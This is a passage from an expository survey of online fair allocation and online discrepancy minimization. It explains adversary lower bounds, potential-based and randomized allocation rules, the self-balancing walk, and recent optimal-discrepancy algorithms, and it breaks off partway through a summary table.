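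On each remaining branch, the adversary also waits until the agents far below their maximin shares outnumber the goods still to come, and then makes the last goods large. No branch needs more than six goods. By increasing r, the adversary can push some agent below any chosen fraction of her maximin share. Zhou and colleagues state the result for deterministic algorithms, but the tree covers every sequence of recipients, so the adversary also defeats randomized ones.

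### Guessing instead of seeing

A non-adaptive adversary can still use such a tree by guessing which path the algorithm will take. It guesses each good's recipient uniformly at random and fixes in advance the sequence of goods that the adaptive strategy would send if those guesses were correct. The values of good t depend only on the guesses for goods 1 to t − 1, so the algorithm has no information about guess t when it allocates good t. Each guess is therefore correct with probability 1/n, whatever the algorithm does, and k guesses are all correct with probability n^(−k).

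The last good needs no guess, because the allocation is unfair whoever receives it. A tree with at most six goods and three agents therefore needs at most five guesses, which are all correct with probability at least 1/243. So for any fraction of the maximin share, there is a fixed list of goods on which a randomized algorithm fails to achieve that fraction with probability at least 1/243.

This bound is often weak because it counts only runs in which every guess is right. An adversary that guessed the first two recipients would produce exactly the random list in the three-good game. Both guesses are right a quarter of the time, so counting only those runs gives expected envy of at least 1.25/4, or about 0.31. The full calculation gave 0.5625 because runs with wrong guesses also produce some envy.

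An adversary can do a lot of harm with guesses that are right only about half the time, when the harm builds up gradually. Jiang, Kulkarni and Singla (2019) give an example in *Online Geometric Discrepancy for Stochastic Arrivals with Applications to Envy Minimization*. Points arrive one at a time on a line from 0 to 1, and an algorithm must immediately colour each one red or blue, aiming for nearly equal numbers of red and blue points in every interval. (This relates to envy because Ana can't envy Bea much if the two pantries split the goods almost evenly within every range of Ana's values.) If all the points were known in advance, alternating the colours from left to right would keep the difference in every interval to at most 1.

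An adaptive adversary can place each new point to the right of all the red points and to the left of all the blue ones. After m points, the red points are all on the left and the blue points are all on the right. Whatever colours the algorithm chooses, at least m/2 points have the same colour, and one interval contains them and no others, so the imbalance is linear in m.

A non-adaptive adversary guesses the colours with coin flips and places the points as if its guesses were right, so all the points it guessed to be red lie to the left of those it guessed to be blue. Each guess is right with probability 1/2, independently of the others, so among m points the numbers of right and wrong guesses typically differ by about √m. Each group occupies its own interval, and at least one group has a colour imbalance of at least half this difference. For 10,000 points, the expected imbalance is at least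 about 40, compared with 5,000 for the adaptive adversary.

Jiang and colleagues note that, on a fixed list, random colouring comes close to this lower bound, with an imbalance of order √(m log m). For any single interval, the imbalance is the coin-flip sum D, with value 1 for points inside the interval and 0 for points outside. Intervals can contain only about m²/2 different sets of points, so a union bound, which adds up the failure probabilities, covers them all.

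The bound for a single interval also holds against an adaptive adversary, but the union bound fails. The adversary could put the last point in any of 2^(m−1) places, depending on the colours so far, so the proof would have to cover exponentially many intervals.

### Can an algorithm hide its coins?

A similar attack works on algorithms that summarize a stream of data using little memory. *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms* (Woodruff and Zhou, 2026) describes one on random sampling, which keeps each arriving number with some small probability. On a fixed stream, the median of a large enough sample is close to the true median. But an adversary who sees which numbers the algorithm keeps can make each new number larger than all those kept so far and smaller than all those discarded. The sample then consists of the smallest numbers in the stream.

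Many streaming algorithms also use the same secret throughout. One of them estimates the sum of squared counts, where an item's count is its number of copies in the stream. It gives each type of item a secret random sign, +1 or −1, adds the signs of arriving items to a counter, and reports the counter's square. On a fixed stream, the estimate is right on average. But a user who can add and delete items while watching the estimate can add one item of each type in turn, keeping it only if the estimate rises. The items kept all have the same sign. With 100 of them, the counter is 100 or −100 and the estimate is 10,000, while the true answer is 100.

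One defence is to limit how much the output reveals. *A Framework for Adversarially Robust Streaming Algorithms* (2020) rounds the estimate so that it rarely changes. For example, an estimate that never decreases and goes from 1 to a million changes only about 20 times when rounded to powers of two. There are then relatively few possible sequences of outputs, and a deterministic adversary produces only one stream for each. If the original algorithm is reliable enough on every fixed stream, a union bound over these streams shows that the rounded version is also reliable against the adversary.

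Differential privacy provides another defence. It is a set of techniques for adding enough noise to published statistics about a database that no single record has much effect on the result. Here the records are the random signs of many separate copies of the algorithm. A noisy median of the copies' estimates is accurate but reveals very little about any one copy's signs. Researchers have used the same idea for dynamic algorithms, which keep an answer up to date as the data change.

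The union bound also applies to allocation, but it requires a very small failure probability. An adaptive adversary with a deterministic strategy can produce up to n^(T−1) different lists of T goods, one for each sequence of recipients of the first T−1 goods. An algorithm that fails with probability δ on each fixed list therefore fails with probability at most n^(T−1)·δ against this adversary, which is a useful bound only if δ is below 1/n^(T−1).

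Few guarantees are still useful when the failure probability δ is that small. On a fixed list, uniform random allocation achieves a PROP1 factor of order 1/log(n/δ). With δ = n^(−T), this is about 1/(T log n), which is worse than what any allocation achieves automatically. Cohen and colleagues' Deficit Allocation algorithm, which favours agents who have received little so far, achieves a factor of order 1/log log(n/δ). With the same δ, it still guarantees a factor of order 1/log(T log n) against an adaptive adversary, with probability at least 1 − 1/n. This factor shrinks as T grows, which is unavoidable by Neoh and Teh's result.

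The other defences, rounding the output and adding noise to it, don't work for online fair allocation because the output is the choice of recipient. A food bank can't round a recipient to make it change less often, and adding noise just means giving the crate to a different pantry. An adversary who knows the values and sees the recipients can also calculate exactly what each pantry holds and how much it envies the others.

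An allocation algorithm can avoid keeping a secret that the adversary could gradually uncover. Before allocating each good, it can calculate the probability that the original algorithm would choose each agent, given the goods and recipients so far, and draw the recipient using fresh randomness. Every sequence of recipients is as likely as it was under the original algorithm, so this gives no extra protection against an adversary who needs to see only the recipients.

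## How much envy can an adaptive adversary force?

An adaptive adversary can force envy of roughly √T after T goods, and good algorithms keep it from forcing much more. Benade and colleagues proved both bounds in 2018, up to small factors, for goods worth between 0 and 1 to each agent. Envy therefore grows without limit, but envy per good shrinks towards zero, which they call vanishing envy.

### The worst goods for random allocation

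Suppose 10,000 goods arrive, each worth 1 to both Ana and Bea, and we flip a coin to decide who gets each one. The difference in value between their bundles is a random walk with steps of +1 and −1, and its standard deviation at the end is √10,000 = 100. The envy is the walk's distance from zero, which averages about 80.

The proof that an adaptive adversary can't raise this average has two steps. The first is to show that the adversary needs only the values 0 and 1. Take one good at one point in the game, and vary only Ana's value for it. Uniform random allocation ignores values, so the change doesn't affect who gets what. In each outcome, the final envy is the largest of several quantities that are linear in Ana's value, so it is a convex function of that value. The average over outcomes is therefore convex too, and a convex function on an interval reaches its maximum at an endpoint, which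 here is 0 or 1.

The second step replaces the zeros with ones. Suppose the adversary's strategy makes some good worthless to Ana, and all the goods that can follow it are worth 1 to everyone. Now raise Ana's value for it from 0 to 1:

- If someone else gets the good, nobody's envy falls.
- If Ana gets it, the highest envy may fall by 1, but only if Ana alone had the highest envy. Say she envied Bea most. There is an equally likely outcome in which Bea gets this good and all the other goods go to the same agents as before. In that outcome, the change raises the highest envy by 1.

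The gains are therefore at least as large as the losses, so the adversary can remove its zeros one at a time, starting with the latest. It ends up sending only goods worth 1 to everyone, regardless of what it has seen.

On this list, the recipients are independent, so Bernstein's inequality applies. With n agents, each good changes the difference between two given bundles by +1 or −1 with probability 1/n each and otherwise leaves it unchanged, so its variance after T goods is 2T/n. For ten pantries and 10,000 goods, the standard deviation is about 45. If T is at least n log T, envy exceeds 10√(T log T/n) with probability at most 1/T, by Bernstein's inequality and a union bound over all pairs. Envy is at most T, so these cases add at most 1 to expected envy, which is therefore O(√(T log T/n)). For smaller T, the food bank can give each agent at most about log T goods.

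Because random allocation ignores values, the same bound holds when the food bank learns the values only after giving a good away. Deterministic rules fail in that setting because the adversary can predict which pantry will get the next good, then make the good worth 0 to that pantry and 1 to the other. Each good adds 1 to the envy of the pantry that doesn't get it, so after T goods one of the two pantries has envy of at least T/2.

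### Why helping the most envious agent fails

If the food bank sees the values in advance, it might give each good to whichever pantry currently envies most. The table, adapted from an example in Benadè and colleagues' journal article, shows how an adversary exploits this rule. A negative number means the pantry prefers its own bundle.

| Good | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's value | 0.5 | 1 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 |
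| Bea's value | 0.5 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Recipient | Ana | Bea | Ana | Bea | Ana |
| Ana's envy afterwards | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.49 | 1.49 | 1.48 |
| Bea's envy afterwards | 0.5 | 0.49 | 1.49 | 1.48 | 2.48 |

From the second good on, the adversary sends a good that the more envious pantry values at 0.01 and the other values at 1. The rule gives it to the more envious pantry, whose envy falls by only 0.01 while the other's rises by 1. After 10,000 goods, both envies are near 4,950, and replacing 0.01 with a smaller value brings them closer to T/2, half the number of goods. Swapping the two bundles would eliminate both pantries' envy.

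Other greedy rules have the same problem. Benade and colleagues found that envy grows in proportion to T if the food bank always gives each good to the recipient that keeps the highest envy as low as possible. Kahana, Segal-Halevi and Hazon (2026), in *Perpetual Fully Online Horizon-Free Approximate Fairness*, consider a rule that maximizes the value of the poorer pantry's bundle. Suppose the first good is worth 1 to both pantries and goes to Ana, and later goods are worth 1 to Ana and 0.001 to Bea. The rule gives the next 1,000 goods to Bea, because she values her bundle at less than 1 until she has all of them. Ana's envy is then 999.

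### A deterministic rule that works

Backward induction guarantees that some deterministic algorithm does at least as well as random allocation, but searching the whole game is computationally infeasible. Benade and colleagues used the method of pessimistic estimators to find a fast algorithm. Before assigning a good, the algorithm considers each possible recipient and estimates how likely high envy would be if all later goods were allocated at random.

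Let f_ij(t) be agent i's value for j's bundle minus her value for her own after t goods, and let λ be the level that envy must stay below. If the remaining T − t goods went to random agents, the probability that i's envy of j ended above λ would be at most

Φ_ij(t) = C^(T−t) · e^(s(f_ij(t) − λ)), where C = 1 + (e^s + e^(−s) − 2)/n.

This is the same exponential bound used for sums of coin flips, with a positive number s in place of λ. Giving the good to a random agent multiplies e^(s·f_ij) by e^(sv) with probability 1/n, by e^(−sv) with probability 1/n, and by 1 otherwise, where v is agent i's value for the good. The average factor is largest when v = 1, and C is that maximum. The potential Φ(t) is the sum of Φ_ij(t) over all ordered pairs of agents, and the algorithm gives each good to the agent for whom the resulting Φ(t) is smallest.

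Three facts prove that this works:

1. **Φ never rises.** Averaged over the n possible recipients, the next good multiplies each exponential by at most C. There is also one fewer good to come, which removes one factor of C. The average of Φ over recipients is therefore no higher than its current value, and the smallest is no higher than the average.
2. **Φ starts below 1.** At the start it equals n(n − 1) · C^T · e^(−sλ). If T is at least n log n, λ = 10√(T log n/n) and a suitable s of order √(n log n/T) bring this below 1.
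3. **A final Φ below 1 means that no envy has reached λ.** After the last good, Φ is the sum of e^(s(f_ij − λ)) over all pairs. A pair with envy of λ or more would contribute at least 1 by itself.

Envy is therefore O(√(T log n/n)) in every run, against either type of adversary. The bound for random allocation has log T in place of log n. The algorithm needs only a short calculation for each good.

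The constant 10 is larger than necessary. For two pantries, C is at most e^(s²/2), and choosing s = λ/T makes the starting potential at most 2e^(−λ²/(2T)). With 10,000 goods, this is below 1 for λ = 118, so the deterministic rule always keeps envy below 118. Random allocation has average envy of about 80 on its worst list, but an unlucky run can go far above that.

With two pantries and such a small s, the rule amounts to multiplying each pantry's value for the crate by e^(s·f), where f is that pantry's envy (negative if it prefers its own bundle), and giving the crate to the pantry with the higher result. At s = 0.0118, a pantry's multiplier is twice the other's when its envy is about 59 higher. In the table, an envy lead of 0.01 was enough to send Ana a crate worth 0.01 to her and 1 to Bea. Under the potential rule, she would need a lead of about 390 to get it.

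### Why no algorithm does much better

To show that √T is close to the limit, Benade and colleagues constructed an adversary that tracks only who has received more goods. Suppose Ana is d goods ahead. The next good is worth 1 to Ana and

v_d = (d + 1)^r − d^r

to Bea, where r is a fixed number between 0 and 1. When Bea is ahead, the adversary swaps the two values. For r = 0.9, the sequence starts 1, 0.87, 0.82, 0.79.

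The algorithm can let one pantry get far ahead or keep the two nearly level. If Ana gets K goods ahead, the goods Bea has lost to her are worth v_0 + v_1 + … + v_(K−1) = K^r in total. Keeping the two nearly level also creates envy, because whenever Ana's lead grows from d to d + 1 and then shrinks back to d, Bea loses a good worth v_d and gets one worth only v_(d+1). For r = 0.9, this raises Bea's envy by 0.13 if the two start tied, but by only about 0.005 if Ana starts 13 goods ahead. These increases are small only when one pantry is already far ahead, and letting it get that far ahead creates a lot of envy.

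At least half of the goods must arrive on one side of the line, say while Ana is ahead or moving ahead from a tie. Periods when Bea leads don't affect Bea's envy in the end, because every good is then worth 1 to her and the two pantries receive equally many before the next tie. Now suppose Bea's envy always stays below M. Ana's lead K then never exceeds M^(1/r), because a lead of K costs K^r. There are about T/4 round trips, each adding at least about r(1 − r)K^(r−2), so

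M ≥ (T/4) · r(1 − r) · M^((r−2)/r), which gives M ≥ (r(1 − r)T/4)^(r/2).

For r = 0.9 and 10,000 goods, this is about 11. Once envy reaches the required level, the adversary sends only worthless goods.

For more than two agents, the adversary adds n − 2 agents who value every good at 0. If the algorithm gives these agents most of the goods, one of them ends up with at least about T/n goods. Ana or Bea values at least half of those goods at 1 each and has received too little to make up for them, so she envies that agent. Otherwise, Ana and Bea receive enough goods between them for the two-agent argument to apply. The adversary can therefore force envy of order at least (T/n)^(r/2) on any algorithm, for every r below 1. The exponent can be arbitrarily close to 1/2, but r cannot equal 1, because all the v_d would then be 1 and round trips would add no envy.

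Kahana and colleagues reached √T itself with a different adversary. For two pantries, their idea works as follows. Pick a target M and a constant R, let f_A and f_B be the two pantries' current envies, with negative values allowed, and define

a = R + M − f_A and b = R + M − f_B.

The next good is worth R/b to Ana and R/a to Bea. If Ana gets it, her envy falls by R/b and Bea's rises by R/a, so the product of a and b becomes

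(a + R/b)(b − R/a) = ab − R²/(ab).

If Bea gets it, the signs swap and the product is the same. The product falls with every good, whichever pantry gets it. As long as neither envy exceeds M, a and b are both at least R, so the values of the goods stay between 0 and 1 and the product stays at or above R². Since the product keeps falling, one pantry's envy must eventually exceed M.

With M = 36 and R = 40, the product starts at 76² = 5,776 and would drop below 1,600 by the 9,629th good. Any algorithm for two pantries and 10,000 goods can therefore end up with envy above 36. Since the potential rule keeps envy below 118, the best possible guarantee is between 36 and 118.

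For n agents, Kahana and colleagues prove that the adversary can leave someone √T/(2e·n) short of her proportional share, provided this number is at least 1. Her envy is at least as large as this shortfall, because she must value some other agent's bundle at her proportional share or more. This bound grows with the full square root of T, but it shrinks faster as n increases than the older bound, which approaches √(T/n) apart from constants. For 100 agents and a million goods, √T/n is 10 and √(T/n) is 100. For two agents, an upper bound of order √T also follows from Joel Spencer's 1977 work on vector balancing.

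### Goods that arrive in batches

A food bank that can keep donations until evening sees a whole day's goods before allocating any of them. Benade and colleagues model this as batches of m goods. If all the goods arrive in one batch, letting the recipients take turns picking gives envy-freeness up to one good (EF1) and envy of at most 1.

Repeating this procedure every day isn't enough, because if Bea always picks first and each batch contains just one valuable good, Ana's envy rises by 1 per batch. The algorithm must allocate each batch in a way that is fair on average, so that it can favour different agents on different days, but that never causes much envy in a single batch.

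The algorithm could place the batch's goods in a row and treat them as a single strip that can be cut anywhere. Walter Stromquist proved in 1980, in work on cake cutting, that n − 1 cuts can divide such a strip into n pieces so that nobody envies anyone else's piece. Each piece has at most two ends, so it contains at most two partial goods. The algorithm could then give each cut good to one of the agents sharing it, with probabilities equal to their shares. Nobody would envy anyone on average, and one batch would cause envy of at most 4, even if an agent lost both of her partial goods while someone else received two whole goods in place of parts.

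The rest of the argument is the same as for single goods. An exponential potential replaces the random draws, and the walk has T/m steps, one for each batch. For example, 10,000 goods in batches of 100 give 100 steps instead of 10,000. When T is at least m log n, the envy is O(√(T log n/m)).

This bound improves on the one for single goods only if a batch contains more goods than there are agents. Random allocation of single goods affects a given pair of agents in 2/n of the steps, but almost every batch may affect every pair. With small batches, the food bank can allocate the goods one by one and keep the older guarantee.

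An adversary can make all but one of the m goods in each batch worthless, which reduces the problem to T/m goods arriving one at a time. This gives a lower bound of order (T/(mn))^(r/2) for every r below 1, so the upper and lower bounds nearly match in their dependence on T/m but not on n. Finding the cuts may be slow. Benade and colleagues formulated the search as a mixed-integer program, a type of problem that can take exponential time, and left open whether a fast method exists for the general case.

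### Guarantees after every arrival

The potential rule for single goods needs to know T, because T determines s. This can let avoidable envy build up early on. Suppose T is 100 million, and the first 10,000 goods are each worth 1 to Ana and 0.1 to Bea. With the value of s that Benade and colleagues use, about 0.00017, an envy of 1,000 hardly changes a pantry's weight. All 10,000 goods go to Ana, and Bea's envy reaches 1,000, although it could have stayed near √10,000 = 100. Kahana and colleagues prove that, for two agents, envy under this rule can grow in proportion to the number of goods for the first √T arrivals.

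One remedy is to restart the rule with T = 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Kahana and colleagues object that this doesn't directly give a guarantee at every intermediate time, but for values between 0 and 1 it does. Within each run, envy must stay below that run's final limit throughout, since the adversary could make all the remaining goods in the run worthless. Each limit is about 1.4 times the one before, so together they add up to at most a constant times the current one. (The first run needs to be long enough for the guarantee to apply.)

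Restarting doesn't help if the highest possible value is unknown. Suppose Ana holds 100 goods, each worth 1 to her and 0 to everyone else, and then a good worth 1,000 arrives. If the algorithm divides all values by the new maximum, Ana's preference for her own bundle shrinks from 100 to 0.1. The potential jumps, so the proof that it never rises fails.

The rule that Kahana and colleagues propose needs neither T nor the highest value. It uses a number z, which is agent i's envy of j divided by her highest value for any good in j's bundle, or 0 if she prefers her own bundle. When j receives a good that i values more than any already in that bundle, the divisor grows. Because z is never negative, the larger divisor cannot increase the part of z that comes from earlier envy, and the good itself adds at most 1.

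For two pantries, the rule gives each good to whichever recipient makes the sum of their two z² values smaller. Suppose a good would raise Ana's z by at most α if Bea got it, and lower it by at least α, stopping at 0, if Ana got it. The average of (z + α)² and (z − α)² is z² + α², which is at most z² + 1. Averaged over the two possible recipients, each square therefore rises by at most 1, and the sum by at most 2. The rule picks the recipient that gives the smaller sum, so after any number t of goods the sum is at most 2t and neither z exceeds √(2t), which is about 14 for 100 goods and 141 for 10,000.

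With many agents, a plain sum of squares gives too little weight to the worst-off pair. The general rule replaces z² with (z² + 4p²)^p, where p is the logarithm of the number of ordered pairs of agents. After t goods, each agent's envy of another is then O(log n + √(t log n/n)) times her highest value for a good in the other agent's bundle. If the model is extended so that agents care less about older goods, this bound no longer grows with t.

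This guarantee is weaker than EFk with the same k. It allows envy of up to k times the value of the best good in the other bundle, whereas EFk allows envy only up to the combined value of the k best goods, and the second-best may be worth much less than the best. It is an open problem whether an algorithm with no advance information can achieve EFk after every arrival with k growing only as √t. Kahana and colleagues achieve k = O(√(t log(nL)/n)), after a short initial period, if goods can have only L different values and the algorithm knows them in advance. For each possible value, their rule balances how many goods worth at least that much each agent has received.

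None of these bounds protects an agent who places little value on each good. If Ana values each of 10,000 goods at 0.01, her total value is 100, so an envy bound of 118 would hold even if she received nothing. Neoh and Teh give a deterministic algorithm that protects her if it knows each agent's highest value for a single good in advance. When T is at least n log n, it guarantees both 19/30-PROP1 and envy of O(√(T log n/n)) in the same allocation, with envy measured in units of each agent's own highest value.

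## How far does envy fall when the adversary cannot see the allocation?

If the adversary has to fix its list of T goods in advance, a randomized algorithm can keep envy to order √(log T) instead of √T. Going from a million goods to a billion raises √T from 1,000 to about 31,600, but √(ln T) only from 3.7 to 4.6. The algorithms that achieve this come from discrepancy theory, which studies how evenly vectors can be split into groups.

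### From crates to vectors

With two pantries, we can write each crate as a vector, (Ana's value, Bea's value). Let w be the sum of the vectors for Ana's crates minus the sum for Bea's. The first coordinate of w is how much Ana prefers her own bundle to Bea's, which is her envy with the sign reversed. The second is how much Bea prefers Ana's bundle to her own, which is Bea's envy. The discrepancy is the larger of the two coordinates in absolute value, so envy cannot exceed it.

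But envy can be much smaller than discrepancy. In the four-donation example, giving Ana the rice and Bea everything else makes w equal to (−0.2, −1.2). The envy is only 0.2, but the discrepancy is 1.2 because Bea strongly prefers her own bundle. Halpern and colleagues list other ways discrepancy is the harder problem. For example, it must stay low after every vector, not just the last, and the vectors may have negative coordinates, whereas no crate has a negative value. An algorithm that limits discrepancy therefore limits envy too, but an adversary that can force high discrepancy may be unable to force high envy.

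With n agents, each good becomes a vector of n values, and the algorithm gives it one of n colours, one per agent. The discrepancy is now the largest absolute coordinate of the difference between any two colours' vector sums.

Most results in this area assume that no vector is longer than 1, where length is the square root of the sum of the squared coordinates. A crate worth 1 to all n agents has length √n, so the food bank first divides all values by √n. The bound on envy is then √n times the bound on discrepancy.

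### Spencer's game

Joel Spencer introduced the online version of the problem in 1977. In each round, an adversary names a vector v of length at most 1, and the player must add it to the running total w or subtract it. The adversary wants w to have a large coordinate.

An adaptive adversary has a very simple strategy, which is to choose a vector of length 1 at right angles to w. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared length of the total then grows by exactly 1, whichever sign the player chooses:

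|w + v|² = |w − v|² = |w|² + 1.

After T rounds the total has length √T. Bansal and Nikolov (2026) show in *Discrepancy Theory* that in two dimensions, one coordinate of the total is at least √(T/2), or about 707 for a million vectors.

An adversary that can't see the signs soon can't tell which vector to choose next. Suppose it starts with (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the total is at one of the four corners (±1, ±1). To be perpendicular to the total, the next vector has to point along one of the two diagonals, and which one depends on whether the first two signs were the same. If the adversary picks the wrong diagonal, the new vector lies along the total, and the player can cut the total's length from 1.41 to 0.41.

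Even against an adaptive adversary, the player can keep the length of the total to at most √T by always choosing the sign that gives the shorter total, because the squared length then grows by at most 1 per round. For two pantries, this limits envy to √(2T), the same bound as for the sum-of-squares rule of Kahana and colleagues.

Deterministic rules like these can't beat √T, even against a non-adaptive adversary. Fair coin flips are unpredictable, but they don't depend on the total, so they don't beat √T either. To beat √T, an algorithm must choose signs at random, with a bias toward those that shorten the total.

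### The self-balancing walk

When Jiang and colleagues linked envy to online discrepancy in 2019, they wrote that an algorithm could beat random colouring only if the inputs were random. Alweiss, Liu and Sawhney (2020), in *Discrepancy Minimization via a Self-Balancing Walk*, showed that it is enough for the adversary to fix the list in advance. Their algorithm adds the arriving vector v to the total with probability

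1/2 − (w·v)/(2c),

and otherwise subtracts it. Here w·v is the inner product, found by multiplying matching coordinates and adding up the results, and c is a constant times log(nT/δ). If v is at right angles to w, the inner product is 0 and the sign is a fair coin flip. The more v points in the same direction as w, the likelier the algorithm is to subtract it. If w·v ever goes outside the range from −c to c, the formula no longer gives a probability and the algorithm gives up, but this is very unlikely.

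For the two pantries, let f_A and f_B be their current envies, with negative values allowed, and let the crate be worth a to Ana and b to Bea. After scaling, Ana gets the crate with probability

1/2 + (a·f_A − b·f_B)/(4c).

Each pantry's claim to a crate is the crate's value to that pantry multiplied by the pantry's current envy. In Bansal and Nikolov's version of the algorithm, c is about 41 for a million crates and a failure probability of 1%. With this c, if a crate is worth 1 to both pantries, Ana's envy is 10 and Bea's is −10, Ana gets the crate with probability 62%.

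Over time, this mild bias keeps the lead small. Suppose every crate is worth 1 to both pantries, and one pantry is x crates ahead. The next crate raises or lowers the lead by 1, with an average change of −x/c. Each crate therefore adds 1 to the average of x² and subtracts 2x²/c, and the two effects cancel when x² averages c/2, or about 20. Even after a million crates, one pantry is typically four or five crates ahead, compared with about 1,000 if fair coin flips had decided each crate.

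### Why the list has to be fixed

The analysis is harder for other lists of vectors. The usual method is to show that some potential function tends not to grow. Alweiss and colleagues explain that this is difficult when v is at right angles to w, because nothing then pulls the total back towards zero. They instead consider every possible run of the algorithm on the same list. After each vector, the totals from all these runs form a cloud of points centred on zero, and they show by induction that the cloud never becomes too wide.

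A simplified version of the argument uses only variances and ignores the rare runs in which the algorithm gives up. Suppose the variance of the cloud is at most c in every direction, and a vector v of length 1 arrives. The biased sign has two effects:

1. On average, it moves each total by −(w·v)/c times v. This shrinks the total's component along v by a fraction 1/c, so a variance of c in that direction falls to (1 − 1/c)²·c, or about c − 2.
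2. The remaining randomness in the sign adds at most 1 to the variance along v.

The variance along v is therefore still at most c. Components at right angles to v don't change, and a short matrix calculation covers the directions in between.

Variance alone can't rule out a rare extreme total during a million steps, so Alweiss and colleagues compare the distribution of the total with a normal distribution. They call a random variable Y a *spread* of X if Y can be made by adding noise to X, where the noise averages zero for every value of X. Adding such noise never lowers the average of a convex function, including the exponential functions used to bound how often extreme values occur. The induction shows that a normal distribution with variance at most 2πc in every direction is a spread of the total, so large totals are rare. This normal distribution has a standard deviation of order √(log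 T), and the largest of T normal values is typically about √(log T) standard deviations from zero. Multiplying the two gives a discrepancy of O(log T) for a fixed number of agents.

The induction works only if the same v arrives in every run. If the cloud is wide in the direction of v, many of the totals have a large component along v, and the bias pulls them back. An adaptive adversary can send a different vector in each run, at right angles to that run's total. Then w·v is 0, so every sign is a fair coin flip and no bias pulls the total back. After a million two-dimensional vectors, the squared length of the total is a million in every run, compared with an average of at most 2c, or about 82, on a fixed list.

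The algorithm is fast because it computes only one inner product per vector. It also works for more than two agents if the food bank divides the goods first between two groups of agents and then within each group.

Dang, Halpern and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Division Under Inaccurate Preferences*, give a variant for n agents that works with slightly wrong values. The algorithm sees only an estimate of each value, with an error of at most ε, and learns the true value after it allocates the good. With probability at least 1 − δ, envy is

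O(√n · (log(nT/δ) + Tε)).

The errors add up, so each one must be very small. With 10,000 crates and errors of up to 0.01, Tε is 100, which equals √T.

### From log T to √(log T)

The cloud in the last proof has a width of order √(log T). *Optimal Online Discrepancy Minimization* (Kulkarni, Reis and Rothvoss, 2023) proves that, for two colours, an algorithm can keep the width constant however many vectors arrive. The largest total over T steps is then O(√(log T)).

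They first round the vectors so that there are finitely many possibilities, then draw a tree of all possible inputs. Each branch is a possible next vector, whereas the trees in earlier impossibility proofs branched according to who received each good. Every fixed list of vectors is therefore a path from the root. If every branch has a sign before the first vector arrives, the algorithm can follow the path and read off the signs.

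To choose the signs, the proof works backwards from the ends of the tree. A total is safe at a node if it lies in a fixed target region K and, for every possible next vector, either adding or subtracting that vector gives a total that is safe at the next node. A theorem by Wojciech Banaszczyk ensures that zero is safe at the start if K is large enough. The required size depends on the number of branches, which is exponential in T, so K must be at least about √T wide. A single set of signs can't do better, because it amounts to a deterministic algorithm.

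Kulkarni and colleagues avoid this problem by choosing signs for N deterministic algorithms at once. The real algorithm picks one of the N at random before the first vector arrives and uses it throughout. K now restricts the N totals as a group, so a few may be large as long as the group is spread out no more than a normal distribution of constant width. N sets of signs need a larger tree, but as N grows, a random group becomes so likely to meet this condition that Banaszczyk's theorem applies.

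So on any fixed list, most of the N algorithms have small totals at every step, and the adversary doesn't know which one the food bank is using. An adaptive adversary could rule out some of the N each time it saw who received a good.

The method doesn't require T as an input, but it is far too slow to use. Kulkarni and colleagues bound its running time by exp(T^(CnT)), where n is the dimension and C is a constant. If C were 1, the bound for dividing ten crates between two pantries would be e^(10²⁰) steps.

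### More than two agents

Suppose a third pantry joins Ana and Bea. The food bank could first divide the crates between the pair and the newcomer, aiming for a 2:1 split, and then divide the pair's crates evenly between Ana and Bea. Halpern and colleagues use a tree of such splits to extend the √(log T) bound to any number of agents.

For an uneven split in which one side should get a share α of everything, we weight each vector v as (1 − α)v if it goes to that side and as −αv if it goes to the other. The weighted total is zero when each side has exactly its share. The algorithm now chooses between two vectors of different lengths, so the theorem about signs on a tree no longer applies directly.

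Halpern and colleagues start from an imaginary allocation that divides every good in exactly the right proportions, so that all the weighted totals are zero. They write the fractions in binary and remove one digit at a time, starting with the last. Removing a digit means rounding it up or down, an even choice that the earlier theorem can handle. Each digit is worth twice as much as the one removed before it, so the combined error stays within a constant factor of the error from the last digit removed. At the end, every good goes entirely to one side.

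The accumulated error also stays bounded, however many splits the tree has. No side's share is more than two-thirds, so a group inherits at most two-thirds of its parent group's error. If each split adds an error of at most e, the accumulated error never exceeds 3e, because two-thirds of 3e plus e is 3e. Any two agents' bundles therefore differ by at most 6e.

For a fixed number of agents, envy is O(√(log T)) with probability at least 1 − 1/Tᶜ, for any constant c. Scaling the values adds a factor of √n, which Halpern and colleagues did not try to improve. They prove that the algorithm exists but give no fast way to run it.

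Because the method limits discrepancy and not just envy, every agent values all n bundles almost equally. If Ana wants only rice and Bea wants only milk, the food bank will still split both foods about evenly.

### A fast algorithm from 2026

Kulkarni and colleagues asked whether a polynomial-time algorithm could also keep the cloud's width constant. *Optimal Online Discrepancy Minimization in Linear Time* (Aden-Ali, 2026) gives one that does this for two colours, using a small, fixed number of inner products per vector. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro found the algorithm and the main proof after Aden-Ali asked it what obstacles prevented improvements to algorithms like the self-balancing walk, and then asked for an algorithm that overcame them.

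The algorithm uses hidden points that start at random positions. When v arrives, a point at position x moves to x + v or x − v with probabilities

p₊ = (1/3) · min{1, e^(−x·v − |v|²/2)} and p₋ = (1/3) · min{1, e^(x·v − |v|²/2)},

and otherwise stays where it is. If the point's position has a standard normal distribution before the move, it has exactly the same distribution afterwards, because moves from x to x + v are as common overall as moves from x + v back to x. The point therefore never drifts away, however many vectors arrive.

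Aden-Ali's algorithm uses three points, because a single point sometimes stays put and the food bank has to give every crate to someone. The three starting positions add up to zero. Each point moves with the probabilities above, but the algorithm coordinates the moves so that they always add up to v or −v. For example, one point may move while the other two stay, or two may move by v and the third by −v. The combined move gives the sign for the arriving vector, so the total w always equals the sum of the three positions.

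With probability at least 1 − δ, the discrepancy never exceeds

√(18 · ln(2T²/δ)).

The proof again needs a fixed list, since a point's distribution stays normal only if v doesn't depend on where the point is.

For two pantries, a million crates and δ = 1%, this formula gives a maximum envy of about 34 against a non-adaptive adversary, after undoing the scaling. An adaptive adversary can force envy above 360 using the strategy of Kahana and colleagues, while the deterministic potential rule keeps it below 1,180. Even against a non-adaptive adversary, the deterministic rule has the better guarantee up to roughly 500 crates. For 100 crates, it keeps envy below about 12, compared with 23 for Aden-Ali's algorithm.

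If the number of agents is a power of two, every split in the tree can be even, so the food bank can use Aden-Ali's algorithm at each one. The vectors that reach a split depend on the coin flips at earlier splits but not on the flips at that split, so they are effectively fixed in advance. Three agents need an uneven split, which Aden-Ali's paper doesn't cover.

| Algorithm | Number of agents | Envy, for fixed n and ignoring constants | Computation |
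|---|---|---|---|
| Self-balancing walk | Any, using a tree of splits | log T | One inner product per split |
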